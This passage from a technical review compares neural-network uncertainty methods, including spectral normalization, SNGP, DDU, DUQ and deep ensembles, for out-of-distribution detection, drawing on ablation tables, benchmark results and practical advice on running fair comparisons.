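The remedy, called a depression mechanism, passes a number from layer to layer that records how close the input has been to the centres so far. The number starts at 1. Each layer multiplies it by a factor slightly above 1, such as 1.05, and caps it at 1, uses it to scale down the layer's responses, and then multiplies it by the largest response to any centre. If that response is 0.01 in the first layer, the second layer's responses shrink to about 1% of their normal size, and each later layer can raise the number by only about 5%. The network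 then learned extremely wide centres that responded to everything, which defeated this mechanism too, so the final version also weakens a centre's response as the centre gets wider.

Gradients vanish in deep stacks of these layers because each layer multiplies by a number that is usually below 1, and the design has no convolutions. Khanna and colleagues therefore used it mainly as a small classifier on frozen features from two general-purpose image models, DINOv2 and CLIP. This classifier detected OOD images better than the largest softmax probability did on all sixteen combinations of model, dataset and near or far OOD images. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 with DINOv2 features, its AUROC was 0.960, against 0.867 for the softmax probability. But relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs no special layers, reached 0.983 in the same example and did better than the classifier on fourteen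 of the sixteen combinations. That included seven of the eight far-OOD tests, so its insensitivity to directions that the classes share did little harm with these features.

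## Testing whether the constraint on features helps

A GP head or a feature density can outperform softmax confidence even on an unconstrained network. A good score for a complete method such as SNGP or DDU therefore doesn't show that the constraint on the feature extractor helped. Testing that requires experiments that vary only the constraint.

### A controlled test

The basic comparison uses the same network and output method, with and without the constraint. A third version should use a strong ordinary regularizer, such as weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. Spectral normalization also shrinks weights, so it may improve accuracy on new data, and a more accurate network may have better uncertainty estimates for reasons unrelated to distance. If weight decay produces the same gain, distance preservation is probably not the cause.

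A user can run the test as follows:

1. Train all three versions with several random seeds. Tune each version separately on familiar validation data, because the best depth or learning rate for an unconstrained network may not suit a constrained one.
2. Measure how well each version's features preserve distance.
3. Measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates with a score that matches the application, such as AUROC on OOD data that played no part in tuning.
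4. Compare accuracy as well, since a change in accuracy could explain a change in uncertainty.

For the second step, one can take many random pairs of held-out inputs and compute the distance between the two inputs and the distance between their features. Spearman's rank correlation then measures how similarly the two distances rank the pairs. Suppose four pairs have input distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and feature distances of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The middle two pairs swap places in the ranking, so the correlation is 0.8. Doubling every feature distance would not change the correlation, which is reasonable because a GP head can adjust its length scale.

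This measure has two weaknesses. Pairs of familiar inputs give no direct information about where the network maps unfamiliar inputs, so adding pairs with one of each would help. Pixel distance is a poor standard of comparison for photographs.

If distance preservation does not improve, the bound may be too loose, or batch normalization may be cancelling it. If preservation improves but the uncertainty estimates do not, the output method may not use feature distance, or the constraint may preserve the wrong kind of distance.

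### Ablations on images, text and DNA

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They compared an ordinary network with one that adds only spectral normalization, one that adds only a GP head, and full SNGP, which has both. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used a Wide ResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, and scored images by their largest class probability. They also trained BERT on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot. It has 150 training sentences for each of 150 kinds of request, and 1,500 other requests that fit none of these kinds. In the DNA task, a convolutional network learned ten classes of bacteria and had to detect sequences from 60 others. The dataset's creators had separated the ten classes from the other 60 by year of discovery.

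| Familiar and OOD data | Ordinary network | Spectral normalization only | GP head only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| CLINC, known and unknown requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
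| DNA, known and unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

Most of the gain in AUROC on images comes from the GP head. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the head raised AUROC by 0.018, and adding spectral normalization then lowered it by 0.004, which is within the variation between runs. The largest gain from spectral normalization on images was 0.011, on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where results varied by about 0.02 between runs. It helped more on the other data, raising AUROC by 0.028 on CLINC and 0.018 on DNA when added to the GP head.

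Spectral normalization and the GP head can change each other's effect on calibration, so testing the constraint with one output layer does not predict its effect with another. On CLINC, the ordinary network had an ECE of 0.024. Spectral normalization alone raised it to 0.037 and the GP head alone raised it to 0.075, but together they lowered it to 0.014. On clean ImageNet photographs, spectral normalization raised ECE from 0.032 to 0.079 with an ordinary output layer and lowered it from 0.017 to 0.013 with a GP head.

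The constraint helped more on text than on photographs, and the bound was also much tighter for text. Tightness does not fully explain the difference, though, because the bound was loosest for DNA, where the constraint still helped.

Constraining the features can also worsen out-of-distribution detection. When Liu and colleagues combined the GP head with DUQ's gradient penalty, AUROC against SVHN was 0.939 for CIFAR-10 and 0.777 for CIFAR-100. Both values are lower than with the GP head alone or with the ordinary network.

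Data augmentation might provide some of the same benefit as the constraint. AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised the AUROC of the GP head alone from 0.964 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Liu and colleagues suggest that AugMix makes the features reflect the differences that matter, which leaves less for spectral normalization to add. Their AUROC results only partly support this. With AugMix, spectral normalization made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but it added 0.015 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, slightly more than the 0.011 it added without AugMix.

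None of these comparisons includes a version with stronger weight decay, so they cannot separate distance preservation from ordinary regularization.

### Density scores with and without residual connections

Mukhoti and colleagues ran a similar ablation for DDU, fitting the density to features from a Wide ResNet-28-10 and from a VGG-16, which has no residual connections. The table gives AUROC averaged over 25 runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

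| Familiar and OOD data | Wide ResNet, unconstrained | Wide ResNet, constrained | VGG-16, unconstrained | VGG-16, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.868 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.743 | 0.741 |

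In the residual network, the effect of spectral normalization ranged from nothing to a gain of 0.05. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet, where the density score was worth using only with the constraint. Without it, density did worse than the same network's softmax entropy (0.781 against 0.815), and with it, density did slightly better (0.831 against 0.826).

In VGG-16, spectral normalization changed AUROC by less than 0.004 on every pair. This fits the theory, in which the lower limit on distances depends on residual connections. The unconstrained residual network beat both versions of VGG-16 on all five pairs. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections already make a network sensitive to changes in its input. That is plausible, but the two networks differ in other ways, and the residual network was more accurate on CIFAR-10, with 96.0% against 93.6%.

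On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, spectral normalization raised the AUROC of plain softmax entropy from 0.774 to 0.854. This gain is hard to attribute to distance, because a softmax layer has no distance term. Accuracy also rose, from 80.3% to 81.0%, so some of the constraint's benefit may come from its general effect on training. Liu and colleagues found no such gain with the same architecture and datasets, where the AUROC of the largest softmax probability was 0.799 without the constraint and 0.798 with it. The two studies used different training procedures and slightly different scores, but their disagreement is still a reason not to rely on one ablation.

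### A benchmark with known uncertainty

OOD detection tests epistemic uncertainty only indirectly. A direct test requires knowing how uncertain a model should be at each input, which real datasets do not include. To make a direct test possible, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, August 2026) keeps real inputs but generates the target values.

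The inputs come from 13 tables of data on subjects such as wine, concrete and diamonds, with 4 to 21 columns each. Each task is built in four steps:

1. Choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over functions. The benchmark uses three kinds: Gaussian processes, sums of regression trees and small random neural networks.
2. Draw one function from the prior and add noise of known variance to its values at the training inputs.
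3. Give the resulting training set to the method under test.
4. Condition the same prior on the same training set, and draw 1,000 functions that remain plausible.

Because the same prior generated the data, the plausible functions represent exactly the uncertainty that remains given the training set, apart from sampling error. As a check, the researchers confirmed that the true function lay inside the central 90% of the plausible values at about 90% of the test points.

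The true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction a(x) is then

EU(x) = σ_f²(x) + (a(x) − m(x))²,

where m(x) and σ_f²(x) are the mean and variance of the plausible functions at x. If they have mean 5 and variance 1, a model that predicts 5 has an epistemic uncertainty of 1, and one that predicts 7 has 1 + 4 = 5. The second term penalizes a poor prediction even where the data determine the answer well. The aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the added noise.

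The full benchmark combines the 13 datasets with three priors, four noise patterns and two ways of choosing training inputs, one of which leaves out the outermost fifth of the data. This gives 312 tasks, each repeated with ten seeds. The researchers tested 17 methods and computed the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty estimates and the true values. They tuned every method on its overall predictions, so the tuning did not select for a correct split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

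For epistemic uncertainty, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Whichever prior generated the functions, the top three methods were an exact GP, a sparse GP that also models the noise, and a version of SNGP with an added noise output. When aleatoric uncertainty was also counted, the sparse GP and the SNGP variant were the two best, because the exact GP assumes that the noise is the same everywhere.

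This is strong evidence that SNGP can rank epistemic uncertainty well, but the setting favors the method. The inputs have at most 21 columns on a common scale, so straight-line distance is much more meaningful between them than between photographs, and a GP can work on them directly.

SNGP reached a correlation of 0.65, while deep kernel learning, which also puts a GP on learned features, reached 0.38. Spectral normalization is one difference, but the two methods also approximate the GP differently, and deep kernel learning compresses its features to two to eight numbers. The comparison alone therefore can't show how much the constraint contributed.

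### Spectral normalization against weight decay

Wizgall and colleagues tested the constraint separately on eight other neural-network methods. They ran each method in a plain version, with spectral normalization, and with weight decay far above the usual range. They tuned each version separately, with spectral bounds between 0.5 and 3. This experiment used a smaller part of the benchmark, with one noise pattern, training inputs from the whole range of the data and five seeds, which gave 195 comparisons per method.

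Four of the methods read epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features:

- Last-layer Laplace computes the variance of the output weights much as SNGP does, but without the random Fourier features.
- Function-space Laplace adds a GP prior on the network's outputs.
- Direct error prediction trains a second network to predict the first one's errors.
- Evidential regression makes the network output the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions.

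The other four methods measure disagreement among predictions. One is the deep ensemble. Bagging differs from it by training each network on a different sample of the data. Monte Carlo dropout compares predictions made with different units switched off at random. SWAG samples networks with weights similar to those reached late in training.

The table gives changes relative to the plain version. Distance preservation is the rank correlation described earlier, computed on the closest quarter of 20,000 random pairs.

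| Method | Distance preservation with spectral normalization | Correlation with true uncertainty, spectral normalization | Correlation with true uncertainty, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.172 | +0.103 | +0.049 |
| Function-space Laplace | +0.155 | +0.108 | +0.046 |
| Direct error prediction | +0.345 | +0.108 | +0.020 |
| Evidential regression | +0.184 | +0.109 | +0.023 |
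| Deep ensemble | +0.179 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| Bagging | +0.150 | −0.026 | −0.035 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.244 | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| SWAG | +0.237 | −0.080 | −0.016 |

Spectral normalization improved distance preservation in all eight methods, while weight decay left it almost unchanged on average. The uncertainty estimates improved only in the four methods that use a single network's features, by about 0.10 each, and weight decay produced at most half of that improvement. The estimates from deep ensembles did not change, those from bagging became slightly worse, and those from SWAG became clearly worse. An ensemble's uncertainty depends on how differently its members extrapolate, and preserving distances within each member does not necessarily make them disagree more where uncertainty should be higher.

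The weight-decay control doesn't completely rule out ordinary regularization as the reason for the improvement. Spectral normalization cut prediction error by more than half in the four methods that benefited, whereas weight decay cut it by 9% to 36%. Better predictions change the true uncertainty, because (a(x) − m(x))² depends on the prediction. The researchers therefore also compared the estimates with σ_f²(x) alone, which is the same for every method. With spectral normalization, the four methods still improved by 0.08 to 0.26.

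### Does distance preservation explain the gain?

A mediation analysis asks whether a treatment works through a particular intermediate change. Here, the treatment is spectral normalization and the proposed intermediate change is better distance preservation. The researchers fitted this regression to the differences from the plain version, using the correlation with σ_f²(x) as the measure of uncertainty quality:

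gain = b₁ · (change in preservation) + b₂ · (change in log error) + b₃ · S + b₄ · (change in depth) + a constant for each dataset.

S is 1 for spectral normalization and 0 for weight decay. If spectral normalization helps only by preserving distance, its advantage over weight decay should disappear once the regression controls for distance preservation, so b₃ should be near zero and b₁ positive. If it helps by making predictions more accurate, b₂ should account for the advantage instead.

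Across all eight methods, b₃ was 0.11 without the intermediate changes in the regression and 0.01 with them. The coefficient for preservation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.25). The coefficient for error was −0.08, and its interval included zero. These coefficients are in standard deviations.

Spectral normalization improves preservation much more than weight decay does, so the effect of preservation is hard to separate in the regression from the effect of spectral normalization itself. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the spectrally normalized networks. Each additional standard deviation of improvement in preservation was associated with an additional gain in uncertainty quality of 0.44 standard deviations for last-layer Laplace and 0.64 for function-space Laplace. Direct error prediction and evidential regression showed no such relationship, so something else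 must explain their gains.

Distance preservation is thus a well-supported explanation only for the two Laplace methods. Even for these, the evidence is correlational, since spectral normalization could change some other property of the features that improves both preservation and uncertainty. The experiment also left out SNGP, but last-layer Laplace uses nearly the same variance formula, and adding spectral normalization brought both Laplace methods close to SNGP's performance.

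### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they use different output methods. Feature distance directly affects the variance in a GP head or a Laplace approximation, but not the disagreement between separately trained networks. Liu and colleagues' image results are consistent with this. Adding spectral normalization to the members of an ordinary ensemble changed AUROC against SVHN by 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and −0.008 on CIFAR-100.

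Depth should also matter, because each block can shrink distances further. In the 2026 experiment, deeper unconstrained networks preserved distances worse for all eight methods, while width had no consistent effect. Spectral normalization improved distance preservation more in deeper networks, and the two Laplace methods gained more from it there. The tuning procedure chose the depths, so these results are associations rather than controlled comparisons.

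By that reasoning, a 28-layer image network should benefit even more, but the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were mostly small, probably because the constraint is less effective in image networks. The 2026 networks had fully connected layers and no normalization layers, so spectral normalization could limit them accurately. In image networks, convolutions, batch normalization and the reduction in dimension all weaken the constraint, and the distances it would preserve are those in pixel space. No study here varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

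The studies also measured different things. The GP head alone already reached an AUROC of 0.964 against SVHN, which left little room for improvement. In the 2026 benchmark, a method has to rank up to 1,500 mostly familiar inputs at a time by epistemic uncertainty, and small distortions of distance may matter more there. In the same paper's test on red and white wines, the best methods for OOD detection depended on the type of unfamiliar input.

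The 2026 benchmark covers only regression, with networks of at most four residual blocks, so its gain of about 0.10 may not carry over to large classifiers. For an image classifier, it makes sense to try the GP head or density score on the existing architecture first and to keep spectral normalization only if it beats both the plain and the weight-decay versions.

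## How single networks and ensembles compare at detecting unfamiliar inputs

The teams that developed SNGP and DDU both reported that a single network detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble, and sometimes better. Their evidence dates from 2021 and 2022 and comes mostly from small images. A November 2026 benchmark confirmed the result for DDU on small images, but DDU did worse than the ensemble on ImageNet. SNGP did worse than an ordinary network on both small images and ImageNet.

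### The original comparisons

In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with ensembles of ordinary networks. The ensembles had ten members for images and text and five for DNA. Every method used its largest class probability as the score. The table gives AUROC, averaged over ten seeds.

| Familiar and OOD data | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
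| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| CLINC, known and unknown requests | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| DNA, known and unknown bacteria | 0.672 | 0.671 |

On photographs, SNGP was better than the ensemble at detecting images from SVHN, whose house numbers look nothing like the training images. The ensemble was better when the OOD images came from the other CIFAR dataset. This may be because a GP head helps most when an input's features lie far from the training data. The features of a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 may lie very close to those of the trucks in CIFAR-10, so distance helps little, but networks trained from different initial weights can still make different predictions for it. On CLINC and DNA, the differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between runs.

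A year earlier, Mukhoti and colleagues had tested DDU against ensembles of five networks. They used the same architecture as Liu and colleagues, a Wide ResNet-28-10, and averaged their results over 25 runs. They scored the ensembles by predictive entropy and by mutual information.

| Familiar and OOD data | DDU | SNGP | DUQ | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
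| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.859 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.831 | 0.789 | did not converge | 0.830 | 0.828 |

DDU was within about 0.01 of the ensemble on every pair, whichever score the ensemble used. DUQ did worse than the ensemble on all three CIFAR-10 pairs, and each gap was larger than the 0.006 gap in DUQ's original test on SVHN.

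Mukhoti and colleagues found that SNGP did worse than the ensemble on SVHN, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. The ordinary networks in the two studies had almost the same AUROC on SVHN, 0.946 and 0.944. But the ten-network ensemble of Liu and colleagues reached only 0.947, while the five-network ensemble of Mukhoti and colleagues reached 0.977. The 0.030 difference is more than twice SNGP's lead over the ensemble in the 2022 study. Ensemble size can't explain it, because the smaller ensemble did better. The training procedures and scores also differed, and either could have contributed. Whether SNGP has an advantage on far-OOD images therefore depends on which study's ensemble it is compared with.

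Mukhoti and colleagues also tested ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from other classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. This selection puts any score computed from class probabilities at a disadvantage. The ensembles in this test had three members.

| Architecture | Softmax entropy of one network | DDU | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
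|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.566 |

DDU beat the ensemble with both residual networks and lost to it with VGG-16. Mukhoti and colleagues see this as further support for constraining the features, although the architectures also differ in other ways. The comparison also favours DDU somewhat, because the images were selected to target confident predictions rather than feature density. Even DDU's best AUROC, 0.632, is too low to be much use in practice.

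### An independent benchmark

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published results for more than twenty methods in their probly benchmark. They used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with three seeds for each method. They scored their ten-member ensembles by mutual information.

For ImageNet, the near-OOD datasets were SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from classes that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. NINCO's creators checked each of its 5,879 images to make sure that no ImageNet class appeared in it. The far-OOD datasets were iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Textures (close-ups of surfaces). For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD dataset was CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD datasets were MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 (a collection of scenes).

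| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Ordinary network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | not tested | not tested | 0.857 | 0.902 |
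| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU again matched the ensemble. SNGP and DUQ scored below the ordinary network on both near and far images, although DUQ's gap on far images was within the variation between runs.

On ImageNet, the ensemble did better than the ordinary network on far-OOD images but was barely better on near-OOD ones. DDU did slightly better than the ordinary network on far-OOD images and much worse on near-OOD ones. The likely causes are unreliable covariances and uninformative feature directions, the weaknesses of density scores described earlier. SNGP did worse than the ordinary network on both near and far images.

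To see how much these differences matter, suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a user sets the threshold so that 5% of familiar images cause a false alarm. The detector then catches 36% of unfamiliar images if its AUROC is 0.820, 29% if it is 0.779, and 16% if it is 0.681.

On ImageNet, an ordinary network with a Laplace approximation had practically the same AUROC as the ensemble on both near and far images. SNGP and DDU did not match the ensemble, and on both kinds of image they did worse than temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on validation data and adds almost no computation. Neither the Laplace approximation nor temperature scaling matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10, so the best single-network method depends on the dataset.

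Averages over several OOD datasets can also be misleading. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, although both count as near-OOD. Its score on NINCO was even higher than on the two far-OOD datasets, Textures (0.825) and iNaturalist (0.815). SNGP trailed the ensemble on all four, by 0.027 on NINCO and 0.073 on Textures.

In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty and place DDU, DUQ and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection with little computation. The CIFAR-10 results support that rating for DDU but not for DUQ. On ImageNet, DDU's near-OOD result is far from top-tier.

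### Abstaining and choosing labels

Besides OOD detection, Hofman and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on selective prediction, in which a classifier abstains on the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores. They varied the share of rejected inputs from none to almost all and averaged the accuracy on the rest. Suppose a classifier gets three of four inputs right. If the wrong prediction is the most uncertain, the accuracy after rejecting zero, one, two and three inputs is 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, which averages 94%. If the wrong prediction is the least uncertain, the average is 48%.

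On ImageNet, the average was 0.935 for the ensemble, 0.928 for DDU, 0.927 for the ordinary network and 0.892 for SNGP. The benchmark used DDU's softmax entropy for this task, so DDU's result does not reflect its feature density. The measure combines accuracy with ranking, so SNGP's low value could mean that it made more errors or that it ranked them badly. On CIFAR-10, all five methods, including DUQ, scored between 0.991 and 0.997, so the task hardly separates them.

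The active-learning tests used CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, one describing handwritten capital letters in 26 classes and the other synthetic, with five classes. The next table gives the test accuracy averaged over all rounds of labelling. Margin sampling picks the examples whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities.

| Model and way of choosing examples | Letters | Synthetic data | CIFAR-10 |
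|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.943 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
| DUQ, distance to class centre | 0.202 | 0.803 | 0.824 |
| SNGP, mutual information | 0.286 | 0.649 | 0.739 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |

The ensemble leads on CIFAR-10 mainly because its predictions are better. Even when the ensemble chose examples at random, it matched the ordinary network using margin sampling. DUQ, which uses a single network, came fairly close to the ensemble.

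On the synthetic data, every distance-aware method and the ensemble did worse than an ordinary network that chose examples at random. Choosing examples by predictive entropy raised the ensemble's average accuracy from 0.783 to 0.857. Hofman and colleagues suggest that examples near the decision boundary are useful to label, and that a purely epistemic score misses many of them. However, ignoring aleatoric uncertainty helped on the pool of mostly ambiguous digits described earlier, so whether to ignore it depends on the pool.

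DUQ and SNGP averaged only 20% and 29% accuracy on the letters, evidently because they failed to train properly with the settings used. A poor choice of examples can't explain the low accuracy, since every run began with 1,000 randomly chosen labels and the ordinary network learned the task well from random examples alone. It makes sense to examine the settings before using the benchmark to judge SNGP.

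### Pretrained weights and untuned settings

For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started every method from the same published weights and trained for another 20 epochs. This may be unfair to methods that constrain the feature extractor. The original training had no such constraint, so the network may already have lost information that a short period of constrained training can't recover. Imposing the constraint can also disturb weights that already worked well.

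The shared starting point also handicaps the ensemble. Its members normally start from different random weights, but here they differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. Independently pretrained members would probably disagree more and might detect more unfamiliar images, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning widened or narrowed the gap between SNGP and the ensemble. Fine-tuning also cannot explain SNGP's poor result on CIFAR-10, because Hofman and colleagues trained all the networks for that test from scratch.

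The settings could explain both results. The benchmark generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, so SNGP used a spectral bound of 6, which Liu and colleagues had chosen for their own networks. A ResNet-18 might keep its accuracy with a much tighter bound than a Wide ResNet can.

The kernel's length scale is another possible problem. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues drew the weights of the random Fourier features with a standard deviation of 0.05, which corresponds to a length scale of 20. Two inputs whose features are 10 units apart then have a kernel value of 0.88, so they count as close neighbours in the GP. With a length scale of 2, the value would be 0.000004. A scale of 20 is sensible if typical feature distances are in the tens, but if they are much smaller, the head's uncertainty will barely increase for unfamiliar inputs. Detecting those inputs would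 then require the extractor to spread its features out during the 20 epochs of fine-tuning.

Using published settings is still informative because many users will do the same. Without tuning, SNGP did badly and the ensemble did well, though this comparison doesn't measure the best SNGP can do.

The 2024 ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well 18 methods distinguish ordinary photographs from versions with mild corruptions, such as noise or blur. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 more epochs with each method and tuned every method's settings on validation data. For methods that produce a distribution over predictions, such as SNGP and ensembles, they tried fourteen ways of turning that distribution into a score and kept the best.

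DDU still came last, with an AUROC of 0.675, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to be its only problem on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis score came first, but it had an unfair advantage as the only method trained to detect these corruptions at this exact strength. Its lead disappeared when the researchers made the corruptions one level stronger.

The best method among those that produce a distribution was a shallow ensemble, which has several output layers on one shared feature extractor. It did better than both SNGP and the full deep ensemble. But when Mucsányi and colleagues used mutual information instead of the uncertainty score that worked best for it, it did only as well as an ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues tested a similar design with mutual information and got an AUROC of 0.50 on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. The two studies used different tasks and training, but a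 method's measured performance can clearly depend heavily on which uncertainty score is used.

### The choice of score

SNGP's uncertainty can be scored in several ways, and the studies used different ones. Liu and colleagues used the largest class probability and got an AUROC of 0.960 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On the same pair of datasets, Mukhoti and colleagues got 0.940 by averaging the probabilities from random draws of the logits and computing the entropy of the average. Hofman and colleagues got 0.884 using the mutual information computed from 100 draws of the logits, but their architecture was also different.

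Liu and colleagues compared four scores on the same trained networks, which isolates the effect of the score.

| Familiar and OOD data | SNGP, largest probability | SNGP, Dempster–Shafer | SNGP, Mahalanobis | SNGP, relative Mahalanobis | Ordinary network, Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.931 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.742 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
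| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.846 | 0.894 | 0.533 | 0.712 | 0.841 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.576 | 0.804 | 0.804 |

(The paper gives 0.902 in its main comparison for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with the largest probability. Its main text also quotes an AUROC of 0.984 for the Dempster–Shafer score on SVHN, but that figure belongs to the GP head without spectral normalization.)

The Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the size of the logits, substantially improved SNGP's detection of SVHN inputs. It made almost no difference when CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar one, and it reduced AUROC when the roles were reversed. It therefore may not be the better choice for near-OOD inputs.

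The Mahalanobis distance worked poorly with SNGP's features, scoring 0.742 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.891 for the ordinary network. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with a GP head keep more background information, which adds noise to the distance. Relative Mahalanobis distance removed most of the problem on that pair, but not on CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

A better score also helps an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, switching from the largest probability to the Dempster–Shafer score raised the ordinary network's AUROC from 0.799 to 0.841. Combining ten such networks but keeping the original score raised it only to 0.812. Liu and colleagues did not report ensembles with the Dempster–Shafer score, so SNGP's 0.982 on SVHN is not directly comparable with the ensemble's 0.947.

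The choice of uncertainty score matters just as much for an ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that predictive entropy works well on curated datasets such as CIFAR-10, because few familiar images are ambiguous and most high-entropy inputs are therefore unfamiliar. Mutual information should work better when ambiguous inputs are common. It also outperformed predictive entropy on ImageNet-O, by 0.04 to 0.06.

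Hofman and colleagues tried a third option with the same ten trained networks. For each class, they took the lowest and highest probability that any member assigned to it. Their epistemic score was the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible for class probabilities within these ranges. For example, if there are two classes and two members give class A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.47 to 1 bit, so the score is 0.53 bits, compared with a mutual information of 0.15 bits.

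This score raised the ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.918 on near images and from 0.928 to 0.952 on far ones. DDU no longer matches the ensemble when the ensemble uses this score. On ImageNet, the score raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.017 on near images and 0.008 on far ones.

Changing the uncertainty score can make a method much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with the expected error rate of the most likely class. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is then zero whenever all ensemble members, or all random draws, agree on the most likely class, as they do for most inputs. With this score, SNGP's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.884 to 0.568, and the ensemble's fell from 0.948 to 0.877. The choice of score made almost no difference to selective prediction on CIFAR-10.

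### Setting up a fair comparison

Since results depend so much on training and scoring, a user deciding between a single network and an ensemble should run the comparison on their own task. The advice for testing the constraint applies here too: use several seeds, tune each method separately on familiar data, and keep the OOD inputs out of tuning. A comparison with ensembles needs some further steps:

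1. Use the same architecture, training data and number of epochs for each network. Train from scratch if possible. If the deployed system will use pretrained weights, start the ensemble members from independently pretrained networks where these are available.
2. Check accuracy first. If SNGP is clearly less accurate than an ordinary network, fix that before looking at its uncertainty.
3. Choose the scores before seeing any OOD results. Report one score that SNGP, the ordinary network and the ensemble can all use, such as predictive entropy, along with the score recommended for each method. For the ensemble, also report mutual information.
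4. Include cheap alternatives. An ordinary network with temperature scaling or the Dempster–Shafer score may already be good enough, and relative Mahalanobis distance requires no retraining.
5. Test near-OOD and far-OOD inputs separately and give the result for each dataset.
6. Check the OOD data for familiar classes. If 10% of the supposedly unfamiliar images actually show familiar objects, a perfect detector will rank them no higher than other familiar images, and its AUROC will be only about 0.95.
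7. Try ensembles of different sizes. In DUQ's original test, going from five to fifteen members raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.009, which is more than the gap between many of the methods above.
8. Measure how many unfamiliar inputs each method catches at the false-alarm rate the application can tolerate. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ considerably at that threshold.

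## Accuracy and calibration under dataset shift

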